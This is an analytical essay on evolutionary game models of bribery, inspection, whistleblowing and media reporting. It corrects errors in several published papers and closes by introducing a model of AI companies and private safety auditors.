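Only the last value exceeds 7, and only the last run ends in compliance. The condition doesn't explain why the middle run fluctuates when the first one settles on cheating. The middle run fluctuates because cheating isn't stable there either. A firm that bribes its agency can still have to pay the fine, and if enough agencies take bribes, the bribe and the fine together make bad drugs more expensive than good ones.

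Local governments end up supervising laxly in all three runs. Strict supervision costs them 7 more than lax supervision, and with these parameter values it can never bring in more than 7.

### The missing term

The trouble is in the equation for the testing agencies. In the letters of the three-population model, let x be the share of firms that comply (by making good drugs), y the share of honest agencies and z the share of media that report truly, and let s be the share of local governments that supervise strictly. According to Zhang and Zhu, honesty beats collusion for an agency by

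x(V − e) + (1 − x)(P + g − b) − (1 − x)(1 − s)zP

The first term, x(V − e), is the agency's net income from testing, counted whenever the firm makes good drugs. It should cancel, because nobody offers a bribe when the drugs are good, and the paper's payoff table gives the agency V − e whether or not it would have colluded. The term remains because Zhang and Zhu left this case out of the colluding agency's expected payoff, in effect assuming that a corruptible agency earns nothing from an honest firm.

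The mistake changes the main result. For the agencies in the best state, Zhang and Zhu find an eigenvalue of e − V, or −2. Because this is negative, they call the state an ESS, provided that testing income exceeds testing cost. Without the spurious term, the eigenvalue is zero and the condition on testing income disappears. The mix of honest and corruptible agencies can then drift, as it did among the smokestack testers.

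How far it can drift depends on the firms. With loose supervision, true reporting and the highest reputation values (4 and 6), good drugs beat bad ones by

−7 + 4(1 − y) + 9y = 5y − 3

Firms keep making good drugs only while more than 60% of agencies are honest, and start to cheat when the share falls below that. Any share of honest agencies above 60% can last until chance changes it.

The numbers in the first table make matters worse. The bribe of 4 happens to equal the fine of 3 plus the forging cost of 1, so P + g − b is zero. The published expression then reduces to 2x − 3(1 − x)(1 − s)z, and the corrected one to

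−3(1 − x)(1 − s)z

This can never be positive, so under the paper's own values the share of honest testing agencies can only fall or stay constant, whatever the other three populations do. If half the agencies were honest at the start, the share could never reach the 60% that compliance requires. Any increase in honesty in the three runs above comes from the term that should have cancelled. The same coincidence explains why the honest share of agencies in the first run settles at a fairly high level below one. Once all firms cheat and all media distort, honest and colluding agencies earn the same, so the share stops changing.

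Two more of the states that Zhang and Zhu list as possible ESSs fail for related reasons. In both, firms make good drugs and media distort. The first has strict supervision, which cannot be stable when every drug is good, because a local government would save 7 by relaxing it. In the second, agencies are willing to collude but no firm needs them to, so colluding and refusing again give them the same payoff.

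An authority could make the missing term a real incentive by withholding the testing fee from corruptible agencies. It would first have to identify them, for example by back-checking their work, as in the three-population model. Zhang and Zhu's model includes no such check.

### When true reporting protects the colluders

The last term in the agencies' equation, −(1 − x)(1 − s)zP, is correct given the payoff table, but its negative sign is surprising because it means that collusion becomes more advantageous as more media report truly. Zhang and Zhu derive this themselves, in a proposition that agencies move towards honesty when true reporting becomes rarer. Yet their abstract presents true reporting as a substitute for government supervision.

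The sign comes from a single entry in the payoff table. When a firm makes bad drugs, its agency colludes and supervision is loose, the firm and the agency both pay fines if the media distort their reporting but pay nothing if the media report truthfully.

The two entries appear to have been swapped by mistake, but the rest of the table is consistent if "true" means faithful to the official test result. Media that report truly would then repeat the forged certificate and call the bad drug good. They would earn only the table's payoff of 3 for good news, and the firm would gain a reputation as a good producer, as the equation for firms implies (though the payoff table shows a loss there). Media that distort would call every drug bad, so they would be wrong about the good drugs but would be the only media to catch the colluders.

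Whichever reading is right, the entry affects firms too. Zhang and Zhu assert that more true reporting always makes good drugs more attractive, but with their basic values, going from wholly distorted to wholly true reporting changes the advantage of good drugs by −6.5(1 − y)(1 − s), which is never positive. At these values, a defamed firm loses 2 in reputation and receives 3 in compensation, a net gain of 1, which is the same as it would get from honest praise.

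Swapping the two entries would make true reporting harm colluders, as one would expect of a watchdog, but it would not be enough to make agencies honest. With loose supervision and wholly true reporting, a colluding agency would receive the bribe of 4 and pay the fine of 3 and the forging cost of 1. This would leave it no worse off than an honest agency, so the fine would have to exceed 3 to make collusion the worse choice.

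### What it takes to keep a watchdog truthful

The media's own incentives deserve a closer look, since few of these models allow a watchdog to lie. In the letters above, true reporting beats distortion by

x(3 − 2) − 2(1 − x)(1 − s)(1 − y)

The first part is the compensation minus the extra revenue, and it applies only when the drugs are good. The second applies when bad drugs, a corrupt agency and loose supervision coincide, in which case truthful reporting leaves the media 2 worse off. If supervision is loose and all agencies collude, media report truthfully only if more than two-thirds of firms make good drugs. The incentive to tell the truth is therefore weakest in a corrupt trade, because it relies on compensation that only a wrongly accused firm can claim.

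Zhang and Zhu also assume that every defamed firm sues and wins. Suppose instead that it wins with probability w. When all drugs are good, distortion costs the media 3w on average and brings in 2, so they report truly only if w exceeds two-thirds. A lower w also discourages the firms. Take the highest reputation values, with honest agencies and media that distort everything. Good drugs then beat bad ones by

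−7 + 4 + 3 − 2 + 3w = 3w − 2

A firm that makes good drugs gives up the saving of 7. It avoids the fine of 4 and the reputation loss of 3, but suffers the defamation loss of 2 and receives compensation of 3w, where w is the share of cases it wins. It gains only if, again, it wins more than two-thirds of its cases. Below that threshold, the media call every drug bad and the firm does better selling bad ones.

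The three-population model leaves out the risk that a media outlet is sued even when the collusion it reports is real. If courts sometimes get these cases wrong, higher compensation also discourages true accusations. A one-in-five risk of wrongly being ordered to pay 3 would raise the reward needed to destabilise full collusion from 4 to 5.2.

### How later models deal with the tie

Honest and corruptible inspectors tie in any model where inspectors lose money only through bribes. Four later models treat this tie differently, and how they treat it largely determines whether they have a stable honest state.

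*Pharmaceutical enterprises integrity supervision strategy when considering rent-seeking behavior* (Chen and Zhu, 2025) also models drug testing. Testing agencies can take bribes, and the watchdogs are drug wholesalers, who discover bad drugs through their own sampling and complaints from hospitals. This time the equation for the agencies is consistent with the payoff table. All eight states in which firms comply have a zero eigenvalue, and none is an ESS. Firms cheat in every stable state, and which of these states occurs depends on the fines and on the costs of supervising and reporting.

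If exposure is certain, an agency refuses a bribe of 5 when the fine plus its cost of forging a test exceeds 5. A fine of 4 and a forging cost of 1.5 total 5.5, just enough for it to refuse. Under loose supervision, a wholesaler can expect a reward of 3 and compensation of 2 for reporting, but reporting costs it 6. It therefore stays silent unless strict supervision adds a fine of 4 for silence. When Chen and Zhu raised both the reward and the fine for silence to 7, wholesalers settled on reporting and fewer agencies took bribes.

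By the paper's own stability condition, the firm's fine must be above a certain level to stop a state with cheating firms, colluding agencies and strict supervision from being stable. The paper mistakenly recommends a fine below that level. With its numbers, the level is 6 and the fine is 4.

*Game-theoretic analysis of governance and corruption in China's pharmaceutical industry* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models auditors who check drug companies' claims on public health insurance, with no watchdog. The regulator pays honest auditors a subsidy even when the company is honest and nobody has offered a bribe, which breaks the tie between honest and corruptible auditors. The state with compliant companies, honest auditors and lenient regulation is stable for any positive parameter values, because a corruptible auditor would always lose the subsidy and also run risks.

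It is hard to see how the regulator could do this in practice. In the payoff table, a corruptible auditor who meets an honest company does the same inspection at the same cost as an honest auditor and receives no bribe, yet only the honest auditor gets the subsidy. The three-population model also rewards honesty when no bribes are offered, but in that model the corrupt inspector skips the work, which a back-check can detect.

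Wang and colleagues also overlook a second state that can be stable, in which companies cheat, auditors take bribes and the regulator is strict. They label it unstable, but their eigenvalues for it are all negative if two conditions hold. The company's illicit gain must exceed the fine, the cost of arranging the fraud and the payments it would have received honestly. The auditor's gain from the bribe and the skipped inspection must exceed the fine, the subsidy and the other risks. A trade that starts out corrupt could then stay corrupt under strict regulation, even though the honest state is also stable.

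In Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *An evolutionary game study on the collaborative governance of environmental pollution*, the local government is the party that can be corrupted. Polluting firms produce more, which helps the local economy and the careers of local officials, and in return the government enforces environmental rules weakly. The benefit b represents these gains rather than a cash bribe. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The media never lie and can expose both the firms and the government.

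In this model, the tie disappears because exposure hurts a lax government even if local firms are clean. This requires the media to keep investigating when there is nothing to find, whereas in the three-population model they would stop. Hu and colleagues keep the media investigating by having the public pay for the investigation regardless of the result. If public funding exceeds the investigation cost of 8, the media stay active, and a state with clean firms, enforcing governments and active media can be stable. In the simulations, the media stayed silent at funding of 6 or less and always investigated at 10.

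In the simulations, firms pollute when the local fine is 15 or less, alternate between polluting and cleaning up when it is between 15 and 30, and clean up for good at 30. The thresholds calculated from the equations are 15.4 and 27.4. Local governments keep the fines they collect, and above 15.4 the revenue makes it worthwhile to enforce the rules against polluters. Firms then clean up, the revenue stops, and enforcement weakens again. The fine must be above 27.4 for firms to clean up even when enforcement is weak.

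These equations also depart from the payoff table. In the table, clean firms get only half the tax relief when the local government is lax, but in the equation for firms they always get all of it. With the halved relief, the upper threshold rises from 27.4 to 30.1. The slip matters more for a policy Hu and colleagues recommend, a higher pollution tax combined with more relief. In their simulation, a tax rate of 2.4 and relief of 55% are enough to make firms clean up. If a lax government grants only half of that relief, as in the table, firms still do better by polluting.

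*Challenging the nexus of power* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also models local governments that collude with polluters, but it includes no outside reporter. Instead, a colluding government loses public trust, a penalty that could in principle take the place of media exposure. In the equation for local governments, this loss is multiplied by the share of firms that produce cleanly, so it falls to zero when every firm seeks to collude. Only the central government's fine can then deter collusion.

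The table compares the five models, with the corrections above. The condition for Cao and colleagues follows from their equations.

| Model | Who can be bought | Who reports | Stable state | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhu | Testing agencies | Media, which may distort | Good drugs with true reporting, but the honest share of agencies can drift | Fine plus reputation effects exceed the firm's saving; compensation exceeds the extra revenue from distortion; enough agencies are honest |
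| Chen and Zhu | Testing agencies | Drug wholesalers | Only states with cheating firms | Full collusion is stable if the fines total less than the extra cost of strict supervision and reporting costs more than it brings in |
| Wang and colleagues | Auditors | Nobody | Compliant companies, honest auditors and lenient regulation; sometimes also full collusion under strict regulation | None for the honest state, given any positive subsidy |
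| Hu and colleagues | Local governments | Media, which never lie | Clean firms, enforcing governments and active media | Funding exceeds the media's cost; exposure costs a lax government more than it saves; fine plus exposure exceed the firm's gain from polluting |
| Cao and colleagues | Local governments | Nobody | Clean firms and active local governments without central inspectors | Reputation at stake plus the cost of colluding exceed the revenue from colluding plus the cost of governing actively |

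### Where the numbers come from

A threshold such as "the fine must exceed the bribe minus the forging cost" doesn't depend on any data. Judging whether a particular fine is high enough requires knowing the size of the bribe, and the models provide very little information about that.

Chen and Zhu make the most visible effort to base their values on data. They list official statistics from several countries and mention field research and interviews with experts, but they tie only two values to published figures. They set the cost of producing bad drugs at 4.3 because Chinese regulators dealt with 514 cases of counterfeit and substandard drugs in 2022, worth 430 million yuan. They set the cost of strict supervision at 4.5 because the national drug regulator had a budget of 450 million yuan for drug supervision. They base the remaining values on earlier literature and what they call the realistic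 background.

Neither figure measures the quantity it is used for in the model. The first is the total value of the bad drugs in a year's cases across the country, but the model's parameter is one firm's cost of making them. If one unit is 100 million yuan, as both figures imply, the bribe of 5 is 500 million yuan, more than the regulator's entire budget for drugs.

The other models have less evidence behind their parameter values. Zhang and Zhu say they based their assumed values on actual conditions and other scholars' research. Hu and colleagues take theirs from earlier papers and China's environmental tax law, and Wang and colleagues give no source for theirs. None of the four papers reports measurements of bribes, the chance of exposure or the loss to an inspector who is caught.

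Assumed values would matter less if the results held over a wide range, but some hang on very small margins. In one simulation Chen and Zhu set the bribe at 6.9, and the populations settled in a state where firms cheat and agencies collude despite strict supervision and reporting wholesalers. In that state cheating costs a firm 19.2 in all and good drugs cost 19.3. With a bribe of 7.1 the state would not have been stable. (They go on to recommend making bribery more expensive for firms, although at 6.9 the higher bribe is also what persuades the agencies to accept.)

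Comparisons between policies have the same problem. Hu and colleagues conclude that media supervision works better than inspection by the central government. To test media supervision, they raised media funding from 4 to 10, which more than covers the cost of investigating, and tripled the damage from exposure. For central inspection, they at most doubled the fine on firms and left the inspection cost at 8. Different increases could have reversed the ranking.

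Wang and colleagues vary how much money the regulator recovers from cheating companies and conclude that this amount directly determines how companies behave. Their payoff table adds the recovered money to the regulator's payoff but does not subtract it from the company's, so the amount can influence companies only by making the regulator stricter.

Most of these researchers present their simulations as a check on the analysis. A simulation uses the same equations as the analysis, so it can catch a mistake in solving them but not a mistake in the equations themselves. Zhang and Zhu found good agreement between their simulations and their analysis, but both contained the spurious term. Deriving the payoff differences again from the payoff table would have revealed the error, and takes an afternoon.

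Researchers could test these models with less data than the long lists of parameters suggest. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the replicator equation follow the same path ten times as fast, to the same end point. The outcome depends only on the ratios between payoffs and, if there is more than one stable state, on the starting shares. A researcher who could show that inspectors' expected penalties exceed the typical bribe would know which side of the inspectors' threshold a trade is on without knowing either amount in yuan.

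## Cycles, tipping points and drift: how learning rules change the outcome

We can use payoff ratios and starting shares to find where a population settles, but some populations never settle. The simplest example is the inspection game, which has only two parties and no bribes. A firm decides whether to cheat, and an inspector decides whether to check. Suppose cheating gains the firm 5, the fine is 8, a check costs the inspector 1, and she earns 4 for each cheat she catches.

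No fixed pair of choices lasts. Firms comply if inspectors always check, but inspectors then stop checking and firms cheat again. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with each side indifferent between its two choices. Firms are indifferent when 8 times the probability of a check equals 5, so inspectors check 62.5% of the time. Inspectors are indifferent when 4 times the share of firms that cheat equals 1, so firms cheat 25% of the time.

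If the fine rises to 10, the inspection rate falls to 50%, but firms still cheat 25% of the time because the cheating rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Raising the inspector's reward from 4 to 5 would cut cheating to 20%. *Green Licenses and Environmental Corruption* (Antoci, Borghesi and Iannucci, 2016) traces this "fine paradox" to work by George Tsebelis in 1989 and summarises two later replies to it.

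Luciano Andreozzi showed in 2004 that the advice reverses if the inspector commits to an inspection rate before firms choose. This can happen in the example if the inspector also loses 2 in reputation for every cheating firm, whether or not she catches it. She can deter all firms by checking just over 62.5% of them, which costs her about 0.63 per firm. If she checks slightly fewer, every firm cheats and she collects rewards for those she catches, so her net loss is only about 0.13 per firm. She therefore prefers to let them cheat, but would prefer to deter them if her reward were 2 instead of 4.

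Tim Friehe found in 2008 that the paradox can also disappear when the two sides' payoffs are linked. They are linked if the inspector keeps the fine. In the example, the cheating rate would then settle at one-eighth with a fine of 8 and at one-tenth with a fine of 10.

### Why the two populations circle

Let u be the share of firms that cheat and v the share of inspectors who check. With the original numbers, the replicator equations are

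du/dt = u(1 − u)(5 − 8v)

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(4u − 1)

Cheating spreads when few inspectors check. Once more than a quarter of firms cheat, inspectors do better by checking, so more of them do. Cheating keeps growing until 62.5% of inspectors check, then declines. When it falls below a quarter of firms, checking is no longer worthwhile, so inspectors check less and the cycle repeats.

The populations return exactly to where they started, because the quantity u(1 − u)³v⁵(1 − v)³ stays constant as they move. From a start of 50% cheating and 50% checking, cheating swings between about 6% and 56% for ever, and checking between about 41% and 81%. The equilibrium sits in the middle and never attracts them. (Selten's result had already ruled it out as an evolutionarily stable state, since it is a mixture between separate roles.)

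Over a full cycle, cheating averages 25% and checking 62.5%, so the fine paradox still holds on average. It would be hard to see in practice, because a researcher who measured cheating before and after the fine rose might record a large fall or a large rise, depending on the stage of the cycle.

The loops also stay closed only if firms and inspectors change strategy purely by imitation. If even a small fraction of them occasionally switch at random, the loops become spirals that wind in towards a point close to the equilibrium. The replicator equation therefore predicts the average here more reliably than it predicts whether the swings continue.

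### Fines that rise with cheating

In *An Evolutionary Game Model for Industrial Pollution Management under Two Punishment Mechanisms*, Wang and Shi (2019) tried to remove the swings by changing the fine. In their model, a polluting firm gains 3.5 by making little effort to cut emissions. Strict supervision costs a local government an extra 1, and the government keeps the fine. With a fixed fine of 4, compliance and supervision cycle in closed loops around a centre that, by their equations, is at 75% compliance and 87.5% strict supervision.

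Wang and Shi then made the fine proportional to the share of firms that pollute, with the maximum fine applying if all of them do. With this change, the populations converge. A rise in pollution raises the fine immediately, before any more governments become strict, which removes much of the delay that drives the cycle.

They conclude that the varying fine controls pollution better. That depends on the maximum, for which they tried two values.

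| Fine | Compliance | Strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | Circles around 75% | Circles around 87.5% |
| Varying, maximum 6 | Settles at 42% | Settles at 100% |
| Varying, maximum 100 | Settles at 90% | Settles at 35% |

With a maximum fine of 6, the system is steady, but firms comply much less than they do on average under the fixed fine. Compliance settles above 75% only if the maximum exceeds 16. With a maximum of 100, firms face a fine of 10 at the resting point, and under a fixed fine of 10 the system would circle around the same 90% and 35%. So varying the fine removes the swings, but the gain in average compliance comes from the larger fine.

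### Tipping between honest and corrupt states

When inspectors can take bribes, the same two populations may cycle or tip into one of two stable states. Antoci and colleagues show both outcomes in a model of officials who issue environmental licences. Dishonest officials in the model take bribes from firms that break the rules and extort money from firms that comply.

Suppose firms comply when officials are honest and cheat when officials are dishonest. A dishonest official gains 3 by taking a bribe from a cheating firm or 2 by extorting a compliant one, and an anti-corruption agency catches a quarter of dishonest officials. If the penalty for either offence is 10, the expected penalty is 2.5, so dishonesty pays when firms cheat and loses money when they comply. Honest officials and compliant firms therefore reinforce each other, as do dishonest officials and cheating firms. If the penalty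 is instead 6 for extortion and 14 for bribery, the expected penalties are 1.5 and 3.5, so dishonesty pays only when firms comply. Officials then extort from compliant firms, firms start cheating, officials become honest, and firms comply again, which restarts the cycle.

*Games of Corruption*, by Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, examines tipping in more detail, using illegal logging as its example. Two loggers share a forest, and each gains if the other does not log illegally. They can jointly hire an enforcer to fine whichever of them does, but a corrupt enforcer will accept a bribe instead. A logger can obey the rules on condition that the partner agrees to an enforcer, agree to an enforcer and then cheat, or refuse an enforcer and cheat openly.

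A logger who has agreed to an enforcer does better by logging legally if the share of honest enforcers exceeds

(c − B)/(A − B)

where c is the cost of logging legally, A the fine and B the bribe. With the earlier values of 5, 8 and 3, this is 40%, the same threshold that firms faced in the three-population model when watchdogs were silent. A fine of 13 would halve it. The fine paradox doesn't apply, because a bigger fine makes honest enforcers more effective and so reduces the number a community needs.

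Corrupt enforcers earn more than honest ones whenever anybody is paying bribes, so the honest share can only fall. It stops falling before it reaches zero because the bribe-paying loggers die out, after which honest and corrupt enforcers earn the same. If the honest share is still above the threshold at that point, everyone ends up logging legally; if it is below, everyone refuses enforcers and logs illegally. From 100 random starting points, Lee and colleagues found that 72 ended in legal logging and 28 in illegal logging.

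How fast each side learns affects these numbers. If enforcers copy one another slowly, loggers have time to settle on legal logging while most enforcers are still honest. Fewer starting points lead to legal logging if enforcers learn as quickly as loggers. Slowing the spread of bribe-taking among enforcers might therefore help an agency, even if it cannot make bribe-taking unprofitable.

The tie at the end leaves room for drift, so Lee and colleagues let enforcers occasionally switch behaviour regardless of pay. When they switched in both directions at the same rate, the honest share settled just under one half, at 45% in the simulation. That was above the threshold, so almost all loggers became legal from any starting point. When honest enforcers were six times as likely to try corruption as corrupt ones were to try honesty, only 13% of enforcers were honest, and 86% of loggers refused enforcers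 and cheated. Although the switches were very rare, they determined which of the two stable outcomes remained in each case.

With a threshold of 40%, corrupt enforcers would have to try honesty at least two-thirds as often as honest ones try corruption. On these grounds, Lee and colleagues recommend educating enforcers. Their inference from the mathematics is reasonable, but they assumed the switching rates, and nothing in the model explains how education would change them.

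When loggers could recognise some corrupt enforcers and all honest ones, 95 of the 100 starting points led to legal logging. Loggers who want to cooperate refuse to hire an enforcer they know to be corrupt. If each has an even chance of recognising a corrupt enforcer, that enforcer loses three-quarters of the fees from pairs of these loggers.

This works because cooperative loggers want an honest enforcer to protect them from their partners. A factory has no such reason to want an honest tester. Lee and colleagues find that the same information makes honest enforcers earn less where cheats who hire enforcers dominate, because the cheats look for corrupt ones. If factories choose their own testers, publishing a list of lenient testers could likewise send those testers more customers.

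### When bribes pay for enforcement

*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) models a population in which anyone can become an enforcer. People meet in groups of five. Cooperators pay 1 into a common fund, which is tripled and shared equally among the group, so each contribution of 1 returns only 0.6 to the person who made it. Defectors pay nothing. Punishers contribute to the fund and pay another 0.5 to run a system of fines, but they may accept bribes from defectors.

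In one of their examples, punishers accept every bribe, and defectors offer a bribe of 0.4 in 80% of encounters. The population then goes round as follows:

- Among cooperators, a defector saves 0.4, so defectors spread.
- Among defectors, a punisher loses 0.9 on the two payments but collects an average of 1.28 in bribes from the other four, so punishers spread.
- Among punishers, there is nobody to fine or take bribes from. Cooperators save the 0.5, so they spread, and the sequence begins again.

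This is a heteroclinic cycle, a circuit of unstable states in which the path out of each leads to the next. The population comes closer to each state on every round and stays there longer, whereas the loops in the inspection game repeat at a steady pace. The population can therefore look settled for a long time before it changes.

In an infinite population, such cycles avoid the collapse of cooperation, as Liu and colleagues say, because a strategy can become arbitrarily rare without disappearing. In a real, finite population, the last punisher may retire while cooperators are in the majority, and then defectors take over for good.

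Whether the three strategies cycle or settle depends only on how a defector's expected loss to each punisher, in fines and bribes, compares with a punisher's expected income from each defector. If the punisher receives more than the defector loses, all three strategies coexist at steady shares. If the amounts are equal, the population moves in closed loops. If the punisher receives less, the population ends in either a heteroclinic cycle or universal defection.

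The steady outcome requires bribes in kind that are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver, such as a job for a relative. In Liu and colleagues' example, a defector pays 0.1 and the punisher receives 0.8. A cash bribe could not produce these payoffs, because the punisher can receive no more than the defector hands over.

Liu and colleagues find it unexpected that corruption can sustain cooperation, but punishers in their model earn nothing for doing the job honestly, so bribes are the only income that can draw anyone into enforcement. A legitimate reward for catching defectors would have the same effect.

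### Free-riding among honest reporters

Whistleblowers inside an organisation face a similar problem, because they have to spend money or time watching their colleagues. Quinteros, Villena and Villena (2020), in *Whistleblowing Behavior in Organizations*, divide employees into three types. Honest employees take no bribes and don't watch their colleagues. Corrupt employees take bribes. Whistleblowers take no bribes, watch their colleagues, and receive a reward when they expose a corrupt one. External auditors may also catch corrupt employees.

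Suppose the bribe is 3 and a corrupt employee who is exposed loses 9, made up of the bribe plus 6 in fines and lost wages. Watching costs a whistleblower 1 and gives her a 50% chance of detecting a corrupt colleague she meets. External auditors catch 20% of corrupt employees.

In an organisation where everyone is honest, a bribe-taker expects to gain 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 1.2, so corruption spreads. The honest state is stable only if the chance of external detection exceeds one-third. Whistleblowers don't help meet this condition, because none are left by then. Like the watchdogs in the three-population model, they give up once there is nothing to find, since their honest colleagues enjoy the same clean workplace without blowing the whistle.

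The net reward for whistleblowing is the reward minus the cost of reporting. Where everyone is corrupt, whistleblowers can spread if half the net reward, minus the cost of 1 for watching, exceeds 1.2, so the net reward must be above 4.4. With these values, the equations give the following outcomes.

| Net reward for exposing a colleague | Long-run outcome with 20% external detection |
|---|---|
| Below 4.4 | Everyone is corrupt |
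| Between 4.4 and 9 | A heteroclinic cycle from honest to corrupt to whistleblowing and back |
| Above 9 | All three coexist; at 10, about 53% are honest, 20% corrupt and 27% whistleblowers |

The switch at 9 comes from the same comparison as in the model of Liu and colleagues. Coexistence is stable if a whistleblower gains more from exposing a colleague than the colleague loses.

Quinteros and colleagues conclude instead that employees end up all honest, all corrupt, or divided between corrupt employees and whistleblowers. They hold that honest employees and whistleblowers can never coexist in the long run because one type always does better. The published version, *An evolutionary game theoretic model of whistleblowing behaviour in organizations* (2021), repeats this. But which type does better depends on how much corruption there is. In the last row of the table, whistleblowing becomes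 more profitable than simple honesty after any rise in corruption and less profitable after any fall.

The divided state they describe does exist when penalties are light and rewards are large. If the total penalty for exposure is only 4, external auditors catch 10%, and the net reward is 10, the organisation settles at about 53% corrupt employees and 47% whistleblowers. Corruption persists even though some corrupt employees are caught, and the rewards sustain whistleblowing. Honest employees die out because they receive neither bribes nor rewards.

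Quinteros and colleagues prefer to combine high rewards for whistleblowers who detect wrongdoing with efficiency wages, which are higher than what employees could earn elsewhere and so make dismissal hurt. They consider the traditional reliance on wages, penalties and external detection usually too expensive or too unstable. The example supports them on cost. Stabilising honesty at 20% detection by wages alone would mean raising an employee's loss from exposure from 9 to 15. Every employee would therefore need a raise of 6, twice the size of the bribe, whereas the employer pays a reward only when somebody earns it.

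Rewards can break up a corrupt workplace, but they cannot make a wholly honest one stable, because nobody earns them there. The fine paradox also returns in the last row of the table, where a harsher penalty reduces the number of whistleblowers but leaves the number of corrupt employees unchanged, because the corrupt share equals the cost of watching divided by the expected reward per corrupt colleague. In a version of their model without copying, Quinteros and colleagues find that better external detection also leaves the corrupt share unchanged, although it turns some honest employees into whistleblowers.

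The outcome depends heavily on how the model treats the cost of watching. In an earlier version, published in *On the Economics of Whistle-Blowing Behaviour* (Villena and Villena, 2012), watching costs more when corruption is common and nothing when there is none. Whistleblowers therefore earn as much as honest employees in a clean workplace and can survive there. With the numbers above and 20% external detection, they keep corruption out as long as they make up more than about 27% of staff.

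Villena and Villena call this state asymptotically stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Corruption does die out, but nothing restores the previous share of whistleblowers. As in the drug-testing model, one eigenvalue is zero and the share can drift. If rewards don't cover the costs of watching and reporting, each small outbreak of corruption also leaves whistleblowers slightly poorer than their honest colleagues, and their share falls. After enough outbreaks, it could drop below 27%, even in a workplace that had stopped every earlier one.

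### What people compare when they copy

All the results so far use the same copying rule, in which people compare their earnings with a colleague's. Verma and Sengupta (2015), in *Bribe and Punishment*, applied a different rule to the same problem. They study harassment bribes, which officials demand for services that citizens are entitled to, such as issuing a passport. The economist Kaushik Basu proposed in 2011 that the law should punish only the official, so that citizens who had paid would be willing to complain.

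Under the standard learning rule, the proposal works well under a wide range of conditions. When the law punishes both sides, a citizen who complains risks a penalty on top of the cost of complaining. When the law punishes only the official and refunds the bribe, a citizen gains by complaining whenever the chance of a successful prosecution times the bribe exceeds that cost. With a bribe of 0.4, a prosecution rate of 40% and a cost of 0.1, a complaint recovers 0.16 on average, which is more than it costs. Complaints therefore spread, and if the penalty is high enough, honest officials take over.

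Under the alternative rule, people compare what they received after each encounter with what the other choice could have brought them, instead of looking at colleagues. They sometimes switch if the other choice seems better. Under this rule, honest officials took over only when penalties and prosecution rates were very high. Over much of the remaining range, honest and corrupt officials coexisted, usually with the corrupt in the majority.

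In one of Verma and Sengupta's examples, the salary is 1, the bribe is 0.4, the penalty is 1.3 and there is no refund. If every citizen complains, a corrupt official earns an average of 0.88 and an honest one earns 1, so the replicator equation leads to complete honesty. Under the alternative rule, only about 44% of officials end up honest, because a corrupt official reconsiders only after a prosecution, which happens 40% of the time. An honest official counts as having missed out in every encounter, since she didn't ask for a bribe, and she switches to corruption with a probability of about 47%.

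Officials may abandon the better-paid option so often because people who have just turned down money think more about that money than about the average penalty. An inspector who can't see her colleagues' bribes has little other information to judge by. The thresholds in the earlier sections mark where honesty pays better, but whether inspectors become honest beyond that point depends on how they learn.

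Basu's proposal also doesn't carry over directly to collusion. A citizen who has paid a harassment bribe is a victim and wants the money back, but a factory that has bribed its tester got the benefit it wanted. Verma and Sengupta cite an experiment in which punishing only one side increased collusive bribery.

### Who copies whom

In all these models, anyone may copy anyone else in the same role. Verma, Nandi and Sengupta (2017), in *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks*, restricted copying to neighbours. Officials could copy only the officials they were linked to, and citizens only the citizens they were linked to. A separate set of links determined which citizens dealt with which officials. Honest officials took over across a wider range of bribes and complaint costs than in a fully mixed population.

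Restricted copying helps because it produces clusters. Corrupt officials end up surrounded by citizens who pay silently, and honest officials by citizens who complain or refuse to pay. The outcome then depends on what happens at the boundary between clusters. A silent citizen there can see a neighbour who deals with an honest official and keeps the full value of the service, while an honest official can see a corrupt neighbour who earns more.

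In the simplest network, with the service worth 1, a bribe of 0.4, a complaint cost of 0.1 and a penalty of 2, the citizen has about an 18% chance of copying the neighbour, and the official has about an 8% chance of doing so. The citizen will therefore probably change first, and the corrupt official will then face someone who complains.

More links among citizens helped at first and then did harm. With a moderate number, complaining spread from cluster to cluster. With many, silent payers could influence citizens far away, and the advantage shrank. More links among officials helped corruption, because news of its profits travelled further. Verma and colleagues found that when each citizen dealt with as many officials as possible, the results approached those of the mixed population. Rotating testers among factories might therefore break up long relationships, as Tirole recommended, but also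 the clusters that protect honest testers.

### Speaking because others will

In a network model, people still look back at what has worked. An employee deciding whether to report misconduct may care more about what her colleagues will do next. Villena and Villena describe a Canadian civil servant, Allan Cutler, whose complaint prompted an audit of a corrupt government sponsorship programme. His department transferred him, and he later lost his job. They argue that reporting harms the whistleblower more when more people in the organisation support the corruption.

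Suppose an employee values stopping the misconduct at 3, and the harm she suffers from retaliation falls steadily from 6 if she speaks alone to 0 if everyone speaks. She does better by speaking if she expects more than half of her colleagues to do so. Universal silence and universal speaking are therefore both self-sustaining. This is the opposite of the whistleblowing models above, in which a reporter gains least when corruption is rare and most when it is everywhere.

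A reward of 1.5 would lower the threshold from one-half to one-quarter. But a credible sign that most colleagues were ready to speak could move the organisation from silence to speaking with no reward. The replicator equation cannot represent that change. Under it, employees in a silent workplace have no one speaking up whom they could copy, so they never learn that speaking together would have been safe.

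## Evolutionary models of AI developers, auditors, regulators and the press

Modellers can get round this limit by letting players occasionally try a strategy that nobody around them uses. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023; journal version 2024) does this in a model of companies that develop AI and the private auditors who test their systems. It examines a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire a licensed private regulator to check whether they meet the targets. The private regulator, called an auditor here, is the inspector.

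An auditor is either good or poor. A good one spends money on staff and tools and detects an unsafe company with probability pH, which is 0.6 in the main example. A poor one saves the money and detects an unsafe company with probability pL, which is zero. Before any government payment, the good auditor's profit rH is −1 and the poor auditor's profit rL is 0. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how safe to be. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a good auditor.

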